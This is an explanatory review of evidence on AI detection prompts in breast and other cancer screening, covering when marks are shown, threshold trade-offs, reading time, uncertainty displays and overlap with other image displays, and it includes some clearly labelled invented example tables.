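Prompts shown on request take time only when the reader asks for them, and a reader who searches first still forms an independent opinion. However, readers have most reason to ask when something already worries them, so unless they request prompts routinely, the prompts will probably help more with doubtful spots than with overlooked cancers.

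Screening programmes have made different choices about when to show prompts. Gommers describes how, for a year from March 2021, radiologists in Córdoba, Spain, saw the software's findings from the start of each reading. In the Capital Region of Denmark, radiologists have had access to marks since November 2021, but only on examinations the software rates as suspicious. They are told to make their own assessment before looking at the marks. These programmes also differed in other ways, such as how many people read each examination, so their results can't show which timing works best.

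### A direct test of timing

Gommers compared marks on request with concurrent marks in a 2026 experiment. Nine Dutch screening radiologists read the same 150 mammograms three times, at least 18 days apart, and the order of the sessions varied at random between radiologists. Half the women had cancer. The software, Transpara 2.1.0, marked any region that scored at least 43 out of 100.

In one session, the radiologists had no AI. In the on-request session, they immediately saw the software's category for the whole examination (low, intermediate or elevated), but the marks appeared only when they clicked a button. In the concurrent session, they saw the category and the marks from the start.

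Gommers deliberately included many examinations on which the software was wrong. The numbers of examinations in this table come from the published percentages:

| | No AI | Marks on request | Marks from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, with a mark (66): recalled | 79.6% | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Cancer, no mark (9): recalled | 27.2% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| Healthy, no mark (36): not recalled | 88.3% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
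| Healthy, with a mark (39): not recalled | 60.1% | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| AUC, all 150 | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Mean reading time | 32 s | 35 s | 35 s |

The AUC was almost identical whether the marks appeared on request or from the start, and the differences in reading time were not statistically significant. AI's effect on AUC depended instead on whether the software was right. On the 102 examinations it got right, AI raised the radiologists' AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 with either timing. On the 48 it got wrong, their AUC fell from 0.38 without AI to 0.23 with marks on request and 0.21 from the start.

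An AUC below 0.5 means that the radiologists tended to rate healthy women as more suspicious than women with cancer. The study was designed so that the software did this for every such pair among those 48 examinations, which made its AUC on them zero. The radiologists made some of the same mistakes without AI, probably because the images were misleading, and with AI their ratings moved closer to the software's ranking.

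For the nine unmarked cancers, there is only weak evidence that marks on request work better than marks from the start. Nine radiologists read the nine cancers, making 81 readings, and recalled the woman in 22 of them without AI, 16 with marks on request and 10 with marks from the start. The difference between 16 and 10 was not significant, and the two displays gave the same information about these cancers, for which timing should matter most. All nine examinations were in the "low" category, which meant that no region had reached the threshold for a mark. With either display, radiologists saw this category as soon as they opened the examination, so they could tell that there were no marks to reveal.

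The category can change how radiologists read even before they see any marks. In Gommers's earlier eye-tracking study, which also showed the category first and the marks on request, radiologists spent 20 seconds on examinations in the low category and 25 seconds on the same examinations without AI. Their gaze covered 7.5% of the breast before they switched on the marks and 4.7% afterwards. Gommers took this as a sign that the arrangement preserved their own search and might limit automation bias. The timing experiment gave little support to that idea, but it didn't test a display that also hides the category.

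All nine radiologists wanted to use AI. Seven preferred to see the marks on request, and three of those would have hidden the category too. Since neither timing was clearly better for accuracy or speed, their preference is a reasonable basis for choosing between these two displays. It is weak evidence about second-read prompts, which the experiment did not include.

### Evidence from bowel screening

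Older studies of CT colonography compared second-read and concurrent prompts. CT colonography is a CT scan of the bowel, which radiologists search for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Incremental benefit of computer-aided detection*, 16 experienced radiologists each read scans from 112 patients once without prompts, once with second-read prompts and once with concurrent prompts. The readings were in random order, at least a month apart.

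Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, compared the results for 102 of those patients with the results of ten radiologists who had never read this type of scan. These ten used only concurrent prompts.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, without CAD | 57.5% | 91.0% |
| Experienced, concurrent prompts | 62.1% | 88.3% |
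| Experienced, second-read prompts | 64.4% | 89.0% |
| Inexperienced, without CAD | 39.1% | 94.1% |
| Inexperienced, concurrent prompts | 53.2% | 88.0% |

To weigh the extra polyps against the extra false alarms, Boone and colleagues calculated a net benefit:

net benefit = change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1 ÷ W) × (1 − p) ÷ p

Here p is the share of screened people who have polyps, assumed to be 25%, and W is the number of false alarms that people would accept to find one more patient with a polyp. In an earlier survey of patients and health professionals, W was six. With these values, losing one point of specificity cancels out a gain of half a point in sensitivity.

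For the experienced radiologists, the net benefit was 6.0 points with second-read prompts (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 10.5) and 3.2 points with concurrent prompts (−1.9 to 8.3). Only the second-read benefit was statistically significant, but the intervals overlap a lot, so this does not prove that second-read prompts are better. The gap was wider for polyps of at least 6 mm, which are more likely to be clinically important. The share of these polyps that radiologists found rose by 9.1 percentage points with second-read prompts and 3.0 points with concurrent prompts.

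Concurrent prompts may be faster. *CT colonography*, by Taylor, Charman and colleagues, compared the accuracy and time efficiency of the two timings, and Health Imaging's *Concurrent CAD utilization speeds CT colonography interpretations* reports that concurrent CAD made reading faster. If both findings hold, a bowel screening service has to choose between finding slightly more polyps and saving time.

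A third arrangement, in which the radiologist looks at the marks first, is meant to provide both benefits. *Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography*, a trial protocol, describes having the radiologist check every mark, then quickly review the rest of the bowel for large lesions, which the software was prone to miss. The researchers expected this to be faster than second-read prompts and equally sensitive, but the protocol presents this only as a hypothesis.

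*The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* describes the same order of work in a British lung screening trial, but with marks from radiographers instead of software. Radiologists first reviewed the marked nodules, then looked for others. Their mean reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes per scan and their sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 90.8%, but false positives rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. Radiographers' marks may be better or worse than software's, so the study is stronger evidence for this order of work than for any software product.

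These results may not apply to breast screening, because the CT colonography software is old and polyps are far more common than breast cancer. Tomosynthesis is probably the closest comparison, since it also requires a long search through many images, but none of the tomosynthesis reader studies described earlier tested second-read prompts.

### Setting the threshold

With a lower threshold, the AI marks more cancers and more normal tissue. In a hypothetical example, a service screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and can choose between two settings.

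| | Stricter setting | Looser setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked | 54 | 57 | +3 |
| Cancers not marked | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Normal examinations marked | 994 | 1,988 | +994 |
| Share of marked examinations with cancer | 1 in 19 | 1 in 36 | |

If each marked examination has one mark, the looser setting adds about 331 false marks for each extra cancer marked. Checking all 994 extra false marks at five seconds each takes about 83 minutes. Reading all 10,000 examinations at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours, so the extra marks add less than 2% to the reading time.

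False recalls could matter more. If readers accept one in 50 of the extra false marks, 20 more healthy women will have to come back for tests. The extra marks also make marks less informative overall. Of the 997 examinations that only the looser setting marks, three (0.3%) have cancer, which is half the rate among all the women screened (0.6%), even though a mark looks like a warning.

If the software marks three more cancers, readers will find fewer than three more, because they would have found some of them anyway and will dismiss the marks on others. Suppose that readers recall 80% of the women whose cancers the software marks and 40% of those whose cancers it leaves unmarked, the second figure being close to that in the Nottingham test. Readers would then find 1.2 more cancers, with about 830 more false marks for each additional cancer found.

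Each extra cancer marked comes with more false marks as the threshold falls. Transpara's manufacturer tested three thresholds. Among 10,000 women, moving from 97% to 80% specificity would mark about nine more cancers, with roughly 200 extra false marks for each. Moving from 80% to 70% would mark only about one more, at a rate of roughly 750 extra false marks per cancer. A programme with a single reader may have reason to accept more false marks than one with two, since it has more missed cancers to recover.

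Even the looser setting in the example is strict by the standards of early CAD. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) set the ImageChecker to detect about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications, and it placed an average of 2.5 false marks on each examination. At that rate, screening 10,000 women would produce about 25,000 false marks, which would take nearly 35 hours to check at five seconds each.

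### How long each mark takes

The five seconds in the example is close to what Schwartz and colleagues measured in ordinary clinical work. They analysed 1,832 screening mammograms that ten American radiologists had read with the ImageChecker. They used only weekend sessions, to avoid interruptions, and measured reading time as the time between one signed report and the next.

Each additional mark lengthened the median reading by 4.35% (95% confidence interval 2.80% to 5.92%). The effect compounds, so a reading that would take 120 seconds without marks takes about 125 seconds with one mark, 149 with five and 184 with ten. The estimated effect ranged from 1.7% to 7.0% per mark for the middle 95% of radiologists. By comparison, each additional image lengthened the reading by 8.7%.

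From their own experience of reading mammograms, the researchers had expected radiologists to ignore the marks when there were many of them. A first analysis seemed to confirm this, but it tested each radiologist separately and so had little power to detect an effect. When the researchers analysed all ten radiologists together, they found no sign that the effect of each mark got smaller as the number rose. Few examinations had very many marks, though, so the result is less certain for those.

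As in the Nottingham study, the marks may not have caused all of the extra time, because images with many marks may take longer to read even without them. The analysis adjusted for breast density, the number of images and the final BI-RADS grade, but these are unlikely to capture everything that makes an image hard to read. The study also had no session without marks for comparison.

If the percentage also holds for faster readers, a mark adds only about 1.3 seconds for a reader who takes 30 seconds. The 994 extra false marks in the example would then take 22 minutes instead of 83. The percentage may not hold, because moving the eyes to a spot and judging it takes some minimum time however quickly a person reads.

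### The size of the mark

Some versions of the ImageChecker drew a larger mark when the software's score was higher. Gilbert and colleagues studied how mark size related to recall decisions at two British centres. Eight readers first viewed the mammograms without CAD, then looked at the marks and decided whether to recall. They had trained for two months on sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, so that they would learn to dismiss false marks.

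The table shows how often they recalled women whose mammograms had small or large marks. For women with cancer, it includes only marks on the cancer.

| Mark | Healthy women recalled | Women with cancer recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, small | 14 of 275 (5%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Mass, large | 19 of 197 (10%) | 49 of 52 (94%) |
| Calcification, small | 2 of 72 (3%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Calcification, large | 5 of 11 (45%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |

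Readers recalled healthy women more often when the marks were larger. Among cancers, mark size was linked to recall only for masses. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that readers may recall calcifications whatever the size of the mark, because benign and malignant ones look so alike that readers often want a biopsy.

These results do not show that a larger mark persuades readers, because the software draws larger marks on regions that look more suspicious, and readers would have worried more about those regions anyway. Many readers may have decided to recall before they saw the mark. Gilbert and colleagues cite an earlier test in which readers were reluctant to overrule marks that the software had circled to show higher confidence, but that test has the same problem. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to show the same region with a small mark to some readers and a large one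 to others.

Current products usually show a numerical score with the mark, which gives the reader similar information more precisely. A service that shows scores can also use a lower threshold with less risk, because readers can discount low-scoring marks.

### Showing results only when the software is sure

A single threshold does not distinguish borderline scores from clear ones. Gommers proposes hiding the software's uncertain results, so that readers see only those likely to be right. None of these studies tested that display on readers, but there is evidence that software can identify many of the cases in which its results are uncertain.

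Much of it comes from a Dutch study led by Sarah Verboom, a member of the same research group. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that the researchers used software to estimate the probability of cancer in 41,469 past screening examinations and the uncertainty of each estimate. The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the probability for the most suspicious region. This entropy is highest when the probability is 50% and falls to zero as the probability approaches 0% or 100%.

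Verboom's team used half the data to choose the cut-offs and the other half to test them. When the software's prediction was certain, it alone determined whether the woman was recalled. When it was uncertain, the original double reading by two radiologists determined this instead.

The software's output was classed as certain for 38% of examinations. Its AUC was 0.96 on those and 0.87 on the rest. Per 1,000 women, combining the software with double reading would have led to 23.6 recalls and found 6.6 cancers, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for double reading alone. No radiologist saw the software's output in this simulation of triage, so the study can't show how readers would respond to a display that hides uncertain results.

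Hiding uncertain results could also remove help where readers need it most. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the software was uncertain about. Those examinations came more often from younger women with dense breasts. Whether to hide the marks on them depends on whether an unreliable mark is better than none for a struggling reader, which the simulation cannot show.

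An image without prompts could mean that the software found nothing suspicious or that it could not tell. A reader who assumes the first may feel reassured without reason, so the display has to distinguish between the two.

The system Hall describes, which researchers presented at the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) conference in December 2026, does so by putting each examination into one of three zones. The "rule-in" zone means a positive AI result is reliable, and the "rule-out" zone means a negative one is. In the "uncertain" zone, the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

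When readers tested this system, their average sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three zones (the article's summary gives 93%). Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly among the three methods. A rise of more than 30 points in sensitivity at the same specificity would normally raise the AUC substantially. The lack of a significant rise suggests that readers mainly became more willing to recall, or that the study was too small to measure specificity and AUC precisely. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, told Hall that larger reader studies and tests in more diverse screening populations are still needed.

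## Whether prompts duplicate other displays

Even an accurate, well-timed prompt set at a sensible threshold can add nothing if something else on the screen has already led the reader to the same spot. A display is redundant if, given the others on the screen, it changes neither the reader's decision nor the reading time. The same prompt can therefore be redundant in one clinic and useful in another where readers see fewer other displays.

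### How much two aids overlap

Suppose a radiologist reads the images of 100 women with cancer, using a synthesized mammogram and AI prompts. The synthesized mammogram would lead the radiologist to 80 of the cancers, and the software would mark 85, including 74 of those 80.

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image leads the reader to the cancer | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Image does not | 11 | 9 | 20 |
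| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The prompts mark 11 cancers that the image did not reveal. If the two aids missed cancers independently, the software would mark 85% of those 20 unrevealed cancers, or 17. It marks six fewer because a tumour that is faint on the image also tends to be hard for the software to detect. With these totals, the prompts could add as few as five cancers or as many as 20, so the accuracy of each aid on its own is a poor guide to how many cancers they find together.

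*Computer-aided detection improves detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiographs* (Schalekamp, van Ginneken and colleagues, 2014) provides real figures for this calculation. Five radiologists and three residents searched chest X-rays from 300 people, 111 of whom had a lung nodule. The readers already had bone-suppressed images, in which software removes the ribs that can hide a nodule. They recorded their findings, then saw the CAD marks and could revise what they had recorded.

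The eight readers had 888 chances to find a nodule and missed 239. The software marked 74% of nodules overall, so it would have marked about 177 of those 239 if its misses had been independent of the readers'. It marked 127, and the readers accepted only 57 of those marks. The readers therefore lost about 50 possible detections because the software tended to miss the same nodules they did, and another 70 because they rejected correct marks. The AUC still rose from 0.812 to 0.841, so the marks were not redundant, although some of the rise may have come from the readers looking a second time.

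### What each display shows

Seven kinds of display or opinion can direct a radiologist to a suspicious area, and each offers something that a mark on a two-dimensional image does not.

| Display | What it shows that a prompt does not |
|---|---|
| Synthesized mammogram | The whole breast in one picture, for comparing left with right and this year with earlier years |
| Synthesized image with software findings blended in | The suspicious tissue itself, made easier to see |
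| Thicker slabs built by AI | All the tissue, in far fewer images than the slices |
| Marks on single slices | The depth of the finding |
| Examination score | How suspicious the whole examination is, even if it has no marks |
| Earlier images | Whether a spot has changed |
| Second human reader | A separate judgement that can draw on earlier images and be discussed |

Readers often have several displays at once. *Synthesized Mammography* cites a 2017 survey in which 35% of breast radiologists who used tomosynthesis looked at the slices, a synthesized mammogram and a separate 2D mammogram.

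The flat mammogram seems nearly redundant when a synthesized one is available. In the Norwegian trial by Skaane and colleagues, readers found 194 cancers with tomosynthesis slices and a flat mammogram, and 189 with slices and a synthesized mammogram. Median reading times for normal examinations were 62 and 58 seconds, respectively. The same trial tested CAD on flat mammograms. Readers found 152 cancers with CAD and 146 without it, and CAD added 3 seconds to the median reading time for normal examinations. But none of the tomosynthesis readers had CAD, so the trial can't show what CAD marks add to slices and a synthesized image.

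### Findings blended into the synthesized image

When software blends its findings into the synthesized mammogram, as in Benedikt's 2018 study, the reader sees a clearer lesion instead of a mark.

James, Giannotti and Chan, in *Evaluation of a CAD (Computer Aided Detection) enhanced 2D synthetic mammogram*, compared this type of image with two others. They used 68 British cases, 34 of them malignant, from women recalled by the screening programme for soft-tissue abnormalities. Two breast radiologists, with 3 and 18 years' experience, rated each case on each type of image, in random order and without knowing which type it was.

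| Image | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Synthesized, with findings blended in | 0.846 |
| Conventional digital mammogram | 0.724 |
| Plain synthesized | 0.683 |

The enhanced image's advantage over each of the others was statistically significant. Because the enhanced and plain synthesized images come from the same X-rays, the difference between them (0.163) measures what the software's findings add to a flat image. But the radiologists did not have the slices, from which the software drew its findings. A radiologist who scrolls through the slices would see some of the same lesions without the software's help, so the benefit in practice is probably much smaller.

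The software enhanced 37 of the 38 malignant lesions, missing only a 5 mm cluster of calcifications, which it was not designed to detect. It also enhanced a lot of harmless tissue, with an average of 3.2 enhanced areas per image. At that rate, a four-image examination would have about 13 enhanced areas, whereas the ImageChecker placed 2.5 false marks per examination in Gilbert's study. The rate might be lower in ordinary screening, because every breast in the British test had already looked suspicious.

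Blending also removes information. With ordinary prompts, a reader can discount a mark with a score of 35, or switch marks off if they distrust them. Neither is possible if the enhanced image replaces the plain one. The findings would also be visible from the start, so they could not serve as a second-read prompt. James and colleagues leave open whether the enhanced image should replace the plain one or be an optional overlay, which would work much like ordinary prompts.

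#### The Japanese tests

Uematsu, Nakashima and colleagues also let readers use the slices in *Comparisons between artificial intelligence computer-aided detection synthesized mammograms and digital mammograms* (2022). Four radiologists rated 388 breasts, 84 with cancer, from a single angled view. In one session they saw a digital mammogram, then the slices as well. In the other they saw a synthesized mammogram that AI had built from the slices, without marks or outlines, then the slices as well.

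| | AUC | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Digital mammogram | 0.863 | 41.4 |
| Digital mammogram and slices | 0.886 | 99.1 |
| AI-built synthesized image | 0.895 | 42.4 |
| AI-built synthesized image and slices | 0.902 | 91.9 |

With the slices available, the AI-built image saved 7.2 seconds, or about 7%. The AUC was 0.016 higher, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.003 to 0.035).

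The study did not include a plain synthesized image, so it cannot show how much of the time saved came from AI. Some of it may have come from replacing the digital mammogram. In the Norwegian trial, a synthesized mammogram made with no AI findings also saved about 6% of reading time on normal examinations. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the study's is a mean from a test set with many cancers and the Norwegian one is a median from screening.

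The table gives clearer evidence about the slices. Adding them to a digital mammogram raised the AUC by 0.023 and took the reader another 58 seconds. Adding them to the AI-built image, which already contained much of what they offered, raised the AUC by only 0.007 and took another 50 seconds.

Uematsu, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated synthesized mammography as a standalone alternative to digital mammography*, went further and removed the slices. Twelve readers rated 200 breasts, 50 of them with cancer. Their AUC was 0.912 with a newer AI-built image alone and 0.906 with a digital mammogram and slices, and they took 57.5 and 122.6 seconds per case respectively. On this evidence, the slices added almost nothing to accuracy and doubled the reading time. If that holds in screening, readers will have no stack to scroll through, and a prompt that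 takes them to the right slice will lose most of its value.

The test was limited because readers again saw only one view of each breast and no earlier images. Seven of the 12 had little or no experience of tomosynthesis, so they may have got less from the slices than experienced readers would. Readers also saw the two types of image in a fixed order, so any practice or memory effect could favour one of them. Fujifilm, which developed the image, provided equipment and support for both Japanese studies.

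### Thicker slabs

AI can also combine neighbouring slices into thicker ones, called slabs, to reduce scrolling. *Mammography Study Reveals Nearly 13 Percent Reduction in Reading Time* (Hall, 2026) reports a test of 3DQuorum, a Hologic product that builds 6 mm slabs. Fifteen radiologists read 391 cases, 106 of them with cancer.

| | 1 mm slices | 6 mm slabs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reading time | 61.9 s | 54.5 s |
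| AUC | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| Recall of cancers visible only as calcifications | 55.8% | 60.5% |

The slabs saved 7.4 seconds, or 12% of the average reading time with slices, slightly less than the headline's figure. Accuracy was no worse. The main worry was calcifications, since thick slabs can blur small, faint ones.

Using slabs instead of slices removed two-thirds of the images but saved only an eighth of the reading time, probably because readers look at each slab for longer and much of the reading time is not spent scrolling. Each slab overlaps the next by 3 mm, so a breast compressed to 60 mm needs about 19 slabs instead of 60 slices in each view.

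Diagnostic Imaging reports results from 119,662 screening examinations before and after the same product entered routine use. Specificity rose, while sensitivity and cancer detection did not change. The two periods were 2018–2019 and 2021–2022, according to *Impact of AI-based Slab Reconstruction Technology on the Diagnostic Accuracy*. By the second period, more women would have had earlier tomosynthesis images for comparison, which could also have reduced false alarms.

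Neither study tested prompts, but slabs can still reduce the time prompts save. In the earlier invented example, prompts shortened a 105-second search by a fifth, saving a net 13 seconds per tomosynthesis reading. If slabs had already cut the search to 70 seconds, the same prompts would save only 14 seconds of searching, or 6 after the time to check a mark. Slabs don't duplicate the prompt's information, because they don't indicate where a cancer might be, but both reduce the same scrolling.

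In an older study, *Pulmonary nodule detection on MDCT images*, three radiologists read lung CT scans from 30 people as thin slices, as thick slabs that display the brightest point at each position, and with CAD. They found more nodules of 3 mm or larger with either slices or slabs than with CAD. Slabs were the fastest to read and CAD the slowest, so the researchers recommended using slabs with thin slices. They did not test CAD and slabs together, so the study does not show whether CAD would have found nodules that the radiologists missed on slabs.

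### Slice marks, scores and earlier images

In the tomosynthesis study by van Winkel and colleagues, clickable marks on a synthesized image saved more time than marks shown only in the slices. They also seemed to improve accuracy more, with a rise in AUC of 0.041 compared with 0.020.

That comparison overstates the advantage of the clickable version. Averaged across the published results for individual radiologists, AUC rose from 0.820 without AI to 0.861 with it for the readers with clickable marks, and from 0.846 to 0.866 for the others. The readers with clickable marks gained more because they started lower, and the two groups ended almost level. The paper also mentions the synthesized image only when it describes the readings with AI. If the readers with clickable marks did not have that image in their unaided readings, their gain includes any effect of the image itself.

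An examination score sometimes adds no information beyond the marks. With MammoScreen 3, for example, a reader who has seen every mark already knows the case score. The score may still save time, because the reader can see at a glance what they would otherwise have to check in four images. Van Winkel's study cannot confirm this, because its readers saw scores and marks together.

Earlier images overlap less with prompts because they mostly let a reader dismiss a suspicious spot that has not changed, while prompts mostly point to spots. The gain in the MammoScreen 3 test, where radiologists had earlier images for every woman, suggests that the two are not redundant. Software that does not use earlier images may also mark the same harmless lump every year, and the reader has to reject it each time.

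Software that analyses only the flat images, as in the Craiova residents' study, cannot help with findings that appear only on the slices.

### A second human reader

Two people who read the same images also overlap only partly in the cancers they detect. In the Norwegian trial, Skaane and colleagues found that one of the two tomosynthesis readers missed 71 of the 227 cancers that the pair detected (31%). The reader with a flat mammogram found 194, and the reader with a synthesized one found another 33. With digital mammography, one of the two readers missed 52 of 175 (30%).

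Software may find things that two human readers miss. *Performance of computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in low-dose CT* used 400 scans from NELSON, a lung screening trial, that two people had read independently. Of 151 findings that needed further evaluation, the two readers together found 78% and CAD found 97%. CAD alone found 33 (22%), but only one of those turned out to be lung cancer in the following year. Nobody read the scans with the CAD marks, so the study can't show how many of the 33 a reader would have accepted.

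On chest X-rays, adding a second reader helped more than adding CAD. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* describes a test with 12 radiologists and 300 X-rays. Average sensitivity for lung nodules was 64% for one reader, 67.8% for one reader with CAD and 73.1% for two readers. In breast screening, CADET II found that one reader with CAD performed nearly as well as two readers without it.

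These studies mostly compare software with a second reader. A programme that already has two readers needs to know what software adds to both. The best evidence on this is the Hungarian work by Ng and colleagues, in which flags raised after double reading helped detect additional cancers. That result may not apply to concurrent marks, which make the two readers less independent.

### Which comparisons isolate the prompt

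| Study | What differed between readings | Does it isolate the software's findings? |
|---|---|---|
| James and colleagues | Findings blended into the synthesized image | Yes, but only for readers without slices |
| Uematsu and colleagues, 2022 | AI-built synthesized image instead of a digital mammogram | No, there was no plain synthesized image |
| Uematsu and colleagues, 2026 | AI-built image instead of a digital mammogram and slices | No |
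| Slab study, in Hall | Slabs instead of slices | No, it did not test marks |
| van Winkel and colleagues, slice marks only | Marks and scores | Yes, but the readers had no synthesized image |
| van Winkel and colleagues, clickable marks | Marks, scores and perhaps the synthesized image | Unclear |
| Skaane and colleagues | CAD marks on flat mammograms | Yes, for flat mammograms only, with different readers in each arm |

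No breast study described here compared reading with and without prompts, both with and without an enhanced image. A chest X-ray study led by Zsolt Szücs-Farkas at the University of Bern came close. Ridley describes it in *CAD, bone suppression find more lung nodules on chest x-ray*. Three readers searched for nodules in 101 patients who had them and 42 people who did not. The team used CAD with ordinary X-rays and with two kinds of image that remove the bones, one made by software and the other by taking X-rays at two energies. The table shows the share of nodules the readers found.

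| | Without CAD | With CAD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary X-ray | 46.9% | 50.3% | +3.4 points |
| Bones removed by software | 49.7% | 51.6% | +1.9 points |
| Bones removed by dual-energy X-ray | 49.2% | 48.6% | −0.6 points |

CAD helped most on the ordinary X-ray and not at all on the dual-energy images, as expected if the prompts partly duplicate the other displays. The evidence is thin because there were only three readers and the changes amount to one to five nodules out of about 155. The ordinary X-ray figure without CAD also comes from the readings paired with dual-energy images, so it is a less exact baseline for the software-processed images. Schalekamp's larger study found that CAD still helped readers who had bone-suppressed images.

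Colonoscopy trials have tested adding AI prompts to an enhanced image during live examinations. Spataru, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy*, reviewed 18 studies that combined techniques for finding adenomas, the growths that can become bowel cancer. One technique, linked colour imaging, increases the contrast between a growth and the tissue around it. In a Japanese trial of 800 patients, all examined with linked colour imaging, adding AI prompts raised the share of patients with at least one adenoma found from 43.5% to 58.8%. In a Brazilian trial of the same combination, in which one experienced doctor examined every patient, the share was 48.0% without prompts and 52.6% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

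An Australian comparison with earlier patients points more toward redundancy. Adding prompts to another enhanced mode left the number of adenomas per examination at 1.71. It also lengthened the examination by almost a minute and raised the share of removed polyps that were harmless from 16.6% to 27%. Spataru and colleagues conclude that few studies show which technique produced a gain, because most lack some of the necessary comparison groups.

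### A two-by-two test

Testing whether prompts duplicate other displays in breast screening requires comparing four versions of the same workstation. All four would show the tomosynthesis slices, a synthesized mammogram and any earlier images. They would differ in whether the prompts are on or off and whether the synthesized mammogram is plain or enhanced. The results in this table are invented.

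| Prompts | Enhanced image | What the cell measures | AUC | Seconds | Highly confident decisions | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Reading with the ordinary display | 0.83 | 60 | 70% | 94% |
| On | Off | What prompts do alone | 0.86 | 52 | 78% | 95% |
| Off | On | What the enhanced image does alone | 0.86 | 53 | 78% | 95% |
| On | On | Whether prompts still add anything | 0.86 | 52 | 88% | 90% |

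The test for redundancy is the effect of prompts when the enhanced image is on, compared with their effect when it is off:

interaction = (both − enhanced image only) − (prompts only − neither)

Prompts raise the AUC by 0.03 with the plain image and don't change it with the enhanced one. The interaction is therefore −0.03, and the prompts are redundant for accuracy once the enhanced image is available. If the AUC with both prompts and the enhanced image had been 0.89, the interaction would be zero and each aid would be contributing separately. If prompts had added nothing with either image, they would be ineffective rather than redundant.

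Prompts save 8 seconds with the plain image and 1 second with the enhanced one. Even if they add no accuracy beyond the enhanced image, they could be worth having if they saved time with both images, for example by taking the reader straight to the right slice. They could also slow reading with the enhanced image if the reader checks the same spot twice.

Confidence needs two columns, because a rise is useful only if the confident decisions are right. In the invented results, prompts on top of the enhanced image raise highly confident decisions from 78% to 88% without improving the AUC, and highly confident errors rise from about four in 100 decisions to nine. This could happen if a reader takes the mark and the enhanced lesion as two opinions that agree, when both came from the same software. Such a prompt would be redundant by the definition above but still harmful. The test should therefore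 record a decision, a confidence rating and a time for every reading, as Sauer, Christner and colleagues (2023) did when they compared slabs with slices in *Artificial-intelligence-enhanced synthetic thick slabs versus standard slices in digital breast tomosynthesis*.

Each radiologist would read every case four times, with the order varied between radiologists. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions, so this would take at least 12 weeks. The cases should include cancers that the software misses. If the same software produces the marks and the enhanced image, an unmarked cancer will usually be unenhanced too.

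An interaction takes more readings to detect than a simple difference, because it compares two differences, each with its own random variation. In the earlier example, about 280 examinations were enough to detect a saving of 5 seconds, but detecting an interaction of the same size would take about 565. Researchers would also have to show that the remaining saving is small, because failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. With 565 examinations, the 95% confidence interval for the saving would extend about 2.5 seconds either side of the estimate, or about 4 seconds after allowing for differences between 20 radiologists. That would be narrow enough to rule out a saving of 8 seconds but not one of 3.

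A clinic that already has enhanced images and will keep them only needs to compare two of the four versions, the enhanced image with and without prompts. This takes two sessions instead of four.
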